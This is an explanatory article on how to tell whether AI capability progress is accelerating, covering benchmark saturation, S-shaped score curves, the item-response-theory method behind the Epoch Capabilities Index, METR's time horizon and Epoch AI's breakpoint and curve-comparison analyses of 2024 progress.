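# Measuring whether AI progress is accelerating: narrow and broad capability indicators

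## What would count as acceleration, and why does a single test not show it?

Researchers track AI progress mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school mathematics problems or programming jobs, used to score successive AI models. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can plot the scores by release date and see the frontier, the best score any model had reached by a given date. People agree that the frontier is rising but disagree about whether improvement is speeding up, holding steady, or slowing towards some limit. Acceleration here means a lasting rise in the rate of improvement.

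Forecasters need to know whether progress is accelerating because doubling the rate halves the wait for any given level of ability. Some developers have also tied safety measures to acceleration, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out three large companies' wording. OpenAI's threshold for AI-automated research is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is, in part, a doubling of the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments that make rules too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

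AI abilities do not all improve at the same rate, so it matters which ones a measure covers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading clock faces got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. A narrow indicator measures one kind of ability, such as competition mathematics, while a broad indicator combines results from many benchmarks, across several kinds of task, into one score.

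Much of the argument about pace concerns reasoning models. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, dates the first of them to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, such as writing formal proofs or code that comes with tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that "reasoning model" is a convenient label for several changes that arrived within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. It also cautions that progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up as it did in mathematics and programming.

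### Four patterns of progress

Suppose ability could be measured in units, as temperature is, and the best model was at 1, 2 and 3 units in three successive years. If improvement is steady, the next three values are 4, 5 and 6. If there is a one-off jump, they are 6, 7 and 8, because the first year adds three units and each later year adds one. If progress accelerates, they are 5, 7 and 9, because the yearly gain rises to two units and stays there. If ability has a ceiling of 5 units, they might be 4, 4.5 and 4.75, because each year closes half of the remaining gap.

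These paths are easy to confuse as they unfold. In the fourth year, the path with a jump reaches 6 while the accelerating path reaches only 5, so the jump looks like the bigger speed-up. Both are at 7 in the fifth year, and the accelerating path doesn't pull ahead until the sixth. The path with a ceiling matches steady progress exactly for a year. A single release, however striking or disappointing, therefore can't establish that progress is accelerating or has hit a ceiling.

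A jump usually has a cause that does not repeat. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, considers the possibility that Anthropic trained the model with more computing power than its past trend would suggest. If so, later models could fall back to a slower pace as computing power returned to trend. To distinguish a jump from a faster rate, Epoch AI fits one straight line to the older kind of model and another to the newer kind. A gap between the lines is a jump, and a steeper second line is a faster rate. The two can occur together.

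The word "exponential" can also cause confusion, because exponential growth can correctly be called either accelerating or steady, depending on the scale used. A quantity that doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8) gains more each year than the year before, so it curves upwards on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth is a straight line.

This happens with real measures of AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broad capability scale and compares it with time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Each extra unit on the scale went with a time horizon about 40 times as long, so a linear rise in capability corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, calls such charts "essentially the same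 picture with a transformed y-axis".

For anything that already grows exponentially, the useful check is whether the growth factor is rising. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the combined revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026 to date. The factor is rising, so total revenue is accelerating even on a logarithmic chart. But a combined growth factor can rise without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as its share of the total grew.

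### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

The invented units above formed what statisticians call an interval scale, meaning that one unit was the same amount everywhere on the scale, as with degrees Celsius. Real scores, such as exam marks, mostly lack this property. In Lewis's example, one person gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics. Benchmark scores are exam marks too, so the rate at which they change need not match the rate at which ability changes.

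The distortion has a fairly predictable shape. A model far below a test's level solves almost nothing on it, and small improvements leave the score near zero. A model far above it solves almost everything and has no room left to improve. In between, the score climbs quickly. Ho and colleagues describe this with the logistic curve, an S-shape that benchmark scores roughly follow in practice. In its simplest form:

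score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

If a model's ability rises by one unit a year, from 1 to 5, its yearly scores on a test of difficulty 3 are 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88%. The yearly gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points. An observer would report acceleration in the third year, when the gain has grown by half, and a plateau by the fifth, when it has shrunk again, even though the model's ability rose at a constant rate throughout.

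The choice of test alone can change the story. Here is the same model on that test and on two others, one three units easier and one three units harder:

| Year | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Middle test (difficulty 3) | Hard test (difficulty 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 88% | 27% |

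The gains shrink from 15 points to 1 on the easy test and grow from 1 point to 15 on the hard test, so progress appears to stall on the first and accelerate sharply on the second.

A single test can also distort a real acceleration. If the model's yearly gain doubles after the third year, so that its ability runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, the middle test shows 12, 27, 50, 88 and 98%. The score rises 38 points in the fourth year but only 10 in the fifth, so progress seems to slow sharply even though ability is still growing at the faster pace. The doubling barely shows on the easy test, because the score was already 95% when it began.

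Progress can slow on one mathematics test while it speeds up on another over the same period. Epoch AI publishes scores on OTIS Mock AIME, modelled on an American contest for strong school pupils, and on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. In June 2024 the best scores in its data were 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. By December they were 73% and 9%, and by August 2025 they were 91% and 27%. From the first interval to the second, progress on OTIS Mock AIME slowed from about 11 percentage points a month to a little over 2, while progress on FrontierMath sped up from a little over 1 to a little over 2.

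We can undo the curve only if we know its shape. In the invented example we do, and the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln(score / (1 − score)), turns 27, 50 and 73% back into evenly spaced steps. Real tests have different curves. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, so the curve does not start at zero. Errors in the answer key can also keep the top of the curve below 100%.

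The conversion also magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. If the model that gains one unit a year takes a test of 100 questions, one more right answer corresponds to about two weeks of progress around the 50% mark, but more than eight months when the score goes from 98 to 99. At such high scores, a lucky guess or a badly worded question could create a false trend.

The tasks in a benchmark may also come in clumps of similar tasks, which a smooth curve doesn't capture. Vaintrob illustrates this in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* with FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. Suppose a new model solves 60 more of them than its predecessor, a jump of 20 percentage points. A better training method may have sped up progress in mathematics generally, or the 60 problems may have been much alike and all blocked by a single missing skill. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to look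 at the problems themselves to find out which happened.

### Saturation, and two ways around it

A benchmark also becomes less useful once it saturates, which means the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score that any model seems able to get. If the scores bunch together lower down, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may later break.

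One study compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-placed models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the error expected for a test of that size, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Its index measures only how close the top scores are, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether it helps.

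Epoch AI estimates that a test usually takes one to three years to saturate. Detecting acceleration requires a stretch of data before the suspected change and another after it, both from when scores are not close to zero or the maximum, and few single tests last that long. Ho and colleagues point out that FrontierMath could not have separated OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2, since both would score zero despite a large difference in ability. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on the OTIS contest problems. GSM8K had almost no room left to show improvement in later models, and scores on the OTIS problems had barely risen above zero.

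One remedy is to combine many tests on a single scale. When some models have been scored on both an easier and a harder test, their results can be used to estimate the difference in difficulty. A series of these overlaps can link an early model to a recent one even if no single test is informative about both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broad indicator of this type. Anterola and colleagues propose using it for safety thresholds because it keeps working as long as some of its component tests remain unsaturated. Vaintrob doubts that pooling cancels the distortions, because benchmarks resemble one another and twenty that show the same trend might amount to about three independent observations.

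The other remedy is to follow one ability across tasks of rising difficulty. In mathematics that could mean moving from word problems to contest problems to FrontierMath, and then to questions that no mathematician has answered. The time horizon applies this idea to software work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert, from about a second to eight hours. Such a measure has a clearer meaning than a pooled score, but it covers a narrower range of abilities. METR's tasks are mostly tidy, self-contained technical jobs with clear criteria for success, and AI may not improve at the same pace on work that involves negotiating with a supplier or finding the relevant facts in a large company's files.

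## How are many tests combined into one measure of capability?

The ECI uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together from scores. In education, these models let researchers compare students who took different exams. Three AI models and two tests are enough to show how the method works.

Suppose scores follow the simple logistic curve, on which a model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and test A's difficulty is set to 0. An old model scores 73% on test A. The curve reaches 73% one unit above the difficulty, so the old model's ability is 1. A middle model, released later, scores 88% on test A, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on a harder test, B, which means its ability is one unit below test B's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. A new model takes only test B and scores 73%, so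 its ability is one unit above test B's difficulty, at 4. The old and new models are therefore 3 units apart, even though they took no test in common.

The comparison between the old and new models depends on the middle model, the only one that took both tests. If it had scored 40% on test B instead of 27%, test B's difficulty would be estimated at 2.4 and the new model's ability at 3.4. The gap between the old and new models would shrink to 2.4 units, so one badly run test could change the apparent amount of progress by a fifth. When many models take overlapping sets of tests, such errors partly cancel. Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the ECI, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about 19% of the possible pairings.

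### The formula

Real benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so the paper gives each one a slope as well:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

In this formula, m stands for a model and b for a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The example above used this formula with every slope equal to 1. Ho and colleagues compare capability and difficulty to Elo ratings in chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

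The slope measures discrimination, or how sharply a benchmark's score rises as capability rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A large increase in ARC-AGI scores can therefore come from a fairly modest gain in capability.

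A benchmark has a steep slope when its questions are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one of them can probably solve most of the rest. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off. Such a test separates models well, but only within a narrow range of ability. A test with questions of very different difficulty covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

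### Finding the values

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an ECI. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports, and Epoch first has to make them comparable. Where guessing earns points, it rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in the questions. The original version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its first three tiers, so the highest achievable score was about 57%, and a raw 27% counts as about 47%.

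If a model has several results on one benchmark, for instance at different settings for how long it thinks, Epoch AI uses the best. The ECI therefore reflects a model's best performance, which may be well above what a user gets from the default setting. Developers may report only flattering results, and Epoch says it limits this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. The index keeps old benchmarks such as GSM8K, which current models have long since saturated, because they help link 2023 models to later ones.

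The next step is to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce the scores as closely as possible. In the example with three models, every score fitted exactly, so we could work through them in order. But with real scores, a model may appear to have a capability of 2 on one test and 3 on another, and no set of values will match both.

Ho and colleagues start with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. A standard computer routine then adjusts them together to make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. The routine estimates 253 numbers in total, covering 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two values that the researchers fix in advance. It uses only the scores, not models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, so if the results rise steadily over time, that trend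 wasn't assumed in advance.

Least squares can give unreliable estimates when data are sparse. If every model scored zero on a new benchmark, raising its estimated difficulty would always improve the fit slightly, so the estimate would rise without limit. Ho and colleagues add a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the square of the estimated values. The estimate then stops rising when any further improvement in fit is too small to outweigh the added penalty. The penalty also pulls all the estimates slightly towards zero, including those based on plenty of data.

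The penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the flat bottom of the curve on them.

The formula predicts individual scores reasonably well, even though the method reduces each model to one number. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. However, some developers' models do consistently better on one kind of task than another.

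Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted just as well, accounting for 86.8% of the overall variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. So the scores support a rise between a floor and a maximum but don't determine its exact shape, which affects whether a unit of capability is the same size across the whole scale.

The paper also checked whether developers tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which large developers had reported results with ten on which they hadn't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or between two and three months of progress at the paper's average rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the gap isn't good evidence of tuning. But a test with so few benchmarks could easily miss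 a modest effect.

The method also has a weakness in how it weights evidence. Standard item response theory uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because question-level results are often unavailable. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its influence would roughly double even though the questions were the same. Related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are both on Epoch's list, raise a similar concern.

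### Where 130 and 150 come from

The scores determine the relative distances between models, but not where zero is or how big a unit is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed values, much as Celsius set his by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

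For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. These two models were at 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points. The ECI scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though people dispute whether that holds in practice.

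Because Epoch fits all the data together, a model's ECI can change without any new result for that model. The original GPT-4 scored 125.7 in an early release of the index and 126.2 in a 2026 release. Such shifts are small, but comparisons of rates of progress should use values from the same release.

### Tests on simulated data

Nobody knows the true capability of a real model, so there is no direct way to check whether the method would detect an acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore simulated one. In a typical setup, they generated 600 imaginary models released between 2020 and 2030 and 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. Capability grew at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise to make the data more realistic.

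They then estimated capabilities from the simulated scores alone. They fitted two connected straight lines to the estimates for the best models of each period. The fitting procedure determined the breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

The method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and when Ho and colleagues raised it eightfold, detection took about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

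The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models progressed at a constant rate, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a prompt for further investigation.

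Even these error rates may be optimistic, because every simulated model had a single true capability, as the method assumes, and real models don't.

### Uncertainty and the Bayesian revision

Since noise has such a large effect, it matters how well Epoch can estimate the uncertainty in each ECI value. It used to do this by bootstrapping, which meant drawing a new set of scores at random from the existing ones, with some repeated and others left out, and refitting the whole index. It did this many times and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

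On 4 November 2026 Epoch published a report on replacing this procedure with a Bayesian model. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The formula relating capability, difficulty and slope is the same, but Epoch estimates the values in it differently.

The least-squares method finds the single set of values that best fits the scores, while the Bayesian method estimates how plausible different sets are given the scores. An algorithm draws thousands of complete sets, favoring more plausible ones. A model's ECI is now the average of its values across these draws, and the middle 90% of those values form its credible interval.

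To judge whether a set of values is plausible, one has to decide how far real scores tend to stray from predicted ones. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere on the scale. But a model that should score 50% could easily get 55% by luck, while one that should score 99% is unlikely to get 94%. Epoch AI therefore uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and makes its spread depend on the predicted score μ:

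standard deviation = 2s_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here s_b is the benchmark's noise level (Epoch writes it σ_b, which is easy to confuse with the logistic function). If s_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The model estimates each benchmark's noise level from the data, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the result.

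A Bayesian model also needs priors, which describe how likely different values are before seeing the data. For capability and difficulty, Epoch uses flat priors over a very wide range, so the model no longer shrinks these values as a ridge penalty would. For slopes, the model instead estimates from all the benchmarks how much they usually vary, and a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one.

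Epoch's Bayesian version also has a stricter rule for including models. Ho and colleagues required at least four scores of any size, whereas the Bayesian version requires four between 10% and 90%. This excludes models whose results are nearly all at the uninformative ends of the curve. Epoch uses all the scores of any model that qualifies, including those outside this range.

The new method makes models easier to compare because every draw contains a value for each of them. The probability that one model is stronger than another is the share of draws in which its value is higher. Separate intervals aren't enough to calculate this probability because they don't show how errors in the two estimates are related. Before the revision, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals overlap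 almost completely, but if an overestimate of some benchmark's difficulty raised both models equally, it would not affect the gap between them.

The two reference models' scores have no uncertainty, because Epoch rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. Any uncertainty about the true distance between the reference models has a larger effect on scores further from them. In the older table, which used the same reference points, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored very close to GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. The estimates are therefore less certain at the frontier, where a recent change of pace would appear.

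### The time horizon

METR's time horizon uses much the same curve, with the time a task takes a human expert as the measure of its difficulty. AI models attempt the same tasks as the experts, and METR fits this formula for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

P(success) is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so the probability is 50%.

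Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. Its 80% horizon is then 15 minutes, meaning it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 15 minutes. Its chance on a four-hour task is 20%. If the slope were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would fall to under four minutes. So two models with the same 50% horizon, the usual measure, can differ greatly in how reliably they do short tasks, and an error in the slope affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

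The formula has the same mathematical form as the one behind the ECI, as a comparison of the parts shows:

| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | C_m | log h |
| Difficulty | D_b, estimated from AI models' scores | log t, measured by timing people |
| Slope | α_b, one for each benchmark | β, one for each AI model |
| Data | Overall scores on benchmarks | Success or failure on single tasks |
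| Unit | Set by two reference models | Human working time |

Because METR knows each task's difficulty in advance, it can fit each AI model separately and doesn't need reference models to set the scale.

But the measure then depends on the human timings, and on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. Timing experts is also expensive, especially on long tasks. If a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, the only way to estimate its 50% horizon is to extend the curve beyond the data.

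*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls METR's procedure good modelling that gets the main story right, but finds problems with the details. It refits METR's data with a Bayesian item response model and concludes that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. It also tries four curves for how the horizon grows over time, which fit the existing data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A good fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence about whether growth will speed up.

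The ECI and the time horizon rank models by capability in mostly the same order. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to estimate how their capability scale relates to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the result on the other 40%. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

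This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The models came out over several years, and later ones tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures of AI ability would rise together. METR's tasks are also mainly software work, so the match can't show that the time horizon would hold for other jobs. And METR's results are now among the 59 benchmarks that go into the ECI, so the two measures are no longer fully independent.

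### Averaging the scores

A simpler way to build a broad indicator is to average the scores. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of each model's results on a chosen set of benchmarks. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a model's score doesn't change when other models are tested.

Averaging works only if every model takes the same tests. In the stitching example, the old model scored 73% on the easy test, the new model scored 73% on the hard one, and the middle model averaged 57.5% over both. If we averaged the available scores, the old and new models would tie and the middle model would come last, although the true abilities are 1 for the old model, 2 for the middle one and 4 for the new one.

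Giving both tests to all three models fixes the ranking. The averages become about 42%, 57% and 86%. But an average can't go above 100%, so it eventually flattens, as the score on a single test does. Between the middle and new models, ability rises by two units and the average rises by about 28 points. If the next model is another two units better, it averages 97%, a gain of only about 12 points. Progress would seem to have slowed by more than half, even though ability rose by the same amount.

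When the publisher of an averaged index replaces easy tests with harder ones, scores drop even though the models haven't changed. Continuing the old series requires running earlier models on the new tests, which can become impossible once developers withdraw those models. The ECI only needs enough models to have been scored on both the old and new tests, so it can track progress over a longer period, but its results depend on a statistical model as well as on the scores.

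## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI has looked for a change of pace in the ECI three times, and each time found that the frontier rose roughly twice as fast after the change as before. The analyses differ more on when the change happened, and they leave open whether progress has been steady since or is still accelerating. Epoch also tried other measures, one of which showed no change of pace.

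### A bend in April 2024

The first analysis used data up to December 2025. The standard ECI excludes models from before 2023, which would have left little more than a year of history before the suspected change. Epoch AI therefore relaxed its rule on how many scores a model needs to be included and extended the index back to December 2021. That gave 149 models, 17 of which set a record when they came out.

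Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

frontier ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the breakpoint. Before T, the last term is zero and the frontier rises by b points a year. After T, it rises by b + c points a year. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for T, excluding the first and last tenth of the range, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

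A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. Epoch therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise each extra parameter and for which lower is better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. Epoch converts those gaps into evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 in favour of a bend.

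With only 17 points, one or two unusual models could produce such a result. When Epoch drew 2,000 random resamples of the frontier models, the bent line scored better than a straight one 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Resampling the whole dataset gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the breakpoint anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. So the evidence for a bend is fairly good, but the estimated date in April is very uncertain.

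Ho and colleagues had already found a breakpoint in the same month, but they used much the same scores, so the two results are hardly independent. The slope on their scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for reporting an acceleration. Their simulations had also shown how often the method produces false alarms.

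Epoch also applied its procedure to METR's time horizon and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. This acceleration was smaller than the one in the ECI and came six months later.

Epoch AI acknowledges two weaknesses in its analysis. First, few benchmark scores exist for models from before 2023, so Epoch warns readers to treat the estimates for those models with caution. The estimate for GPT-3.5, for example, is 118.6, with an interval from 104.3 to 122.2. Second, Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one. If progress had been speeding up gradually all along, a bent line would still have fit the data better than a straight one, even if nothing in particular happened in April 2024.

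### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report dealt with the second weakness by comparing eight curves. It also widened the evidence to four measures of capability, including the ECI, extended back to a GPT-3.5 result from March 2022, and the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.

The third was a mathematics index that Epoch built for the purpose. It combines results from MATH Level 5 (hard school competition problems), OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests. Here Epoch had results for individual questions, so it could use standard item response theory. It set the scale with the same two reference models as the ECI.

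The fourth measure applied the same approach to WeirdML V2, the current version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems, and corrected for guessing and for tasks whose maximum score is below 100%.

These are the curves, from the slowest growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope between the two kinds of model |
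| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Heads for infinity at date t₀ |

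The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential curve on that scale would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Epoch restricted the smooth curves to steady or rising rates. The comparison could distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but it included no curve that gradually levels off towards a ceiling.

The choice of data points also matters, because developers now release models much more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If every record-setting release counts equally, recent months carry much more weight than 2023 does.

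Epoch AI therefore prepared each dataset in four ways:

- The first version had one point for every model that beat all earlier ones on release.
- The second kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- The third had one point for every day, equal to the best score available on that day, so the frontier looked like a staircase.
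- The fourth also had a point for every day, but replaced each stair with a slope running from one record to the next.

The fourth version keeps a faster release schedule from passing for faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four.

### Testing the curves on later models

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on AI models that were not used to fit it, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error on later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted every curve and measured the error again, repeating this until the end of the series. The starting dates for the other measures ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve started with at least four or five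 data points.

Epoch measured the forecast errors over several horizons, from the next model alone to all models in the following year. It chose six months as the main horizon before running the comparison. A much shorter horizon hardly tests a forecast, and a much longer one leaves too few forecasts to score.

One step of the process is easy to reproduce with the ECI values that Epoch published in September 2026. Suppose it is August 2025 and GPT-5 has just come out. We fit one line to all 11 record-setting models since GPT-4, and another to the six reasoning models among them. Over the next six months, four models set new records:

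| Model | Actual ECI | Forecast from the single line | Forecast from reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |

Epoch's method combines the four misses into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the reasoning line. The reasoning line does better here, but by less than half a point, and the scores of most of these models are uncertain by two or three points in either direction.

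The result also depends on one model. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, the single line's error falls to 1.4 and the reasoning line's rises to 1.6, reversing their ranking. Epoch tested for this sensitivity in the full comparison by leaving out one model at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data in the daily versions, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch calls this technique approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test.

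Cross-validation also can't remove the effect of hindsight. Each curve was fitted without the later scores, but the researchers knew by April 2026 that reasoning models had done well. Someone choosing curves in mid-2024 would have had little reason to include a separate line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best across the three measures. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

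The split probably did well because it is the only one of the eight curves that allows a jump. The two parts of the bent line have to meet, and the smooth curves have no breaks. If reasoning models did bring both a jump in level and a steeper slope, the other curves have to spread that jump over the surrounding months, making them too high in some months and too low in others.

Even so, several of the faster-than-linear curves predicted almost as well on each measure, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Over a year or two, a straight line and a gentle curve are nearly the same. If one frontier rises by 14 points every year, and another starts at 12 points a year and speeds up evenly to 16 by the end of the second year, both gain 28 points in those two years and are never more than one point apart. If both continue the same way for another two years, the gap grows to 8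 points. Telling them apart requires waiting, or measuring much more precisely than the ECI does at the frontier.

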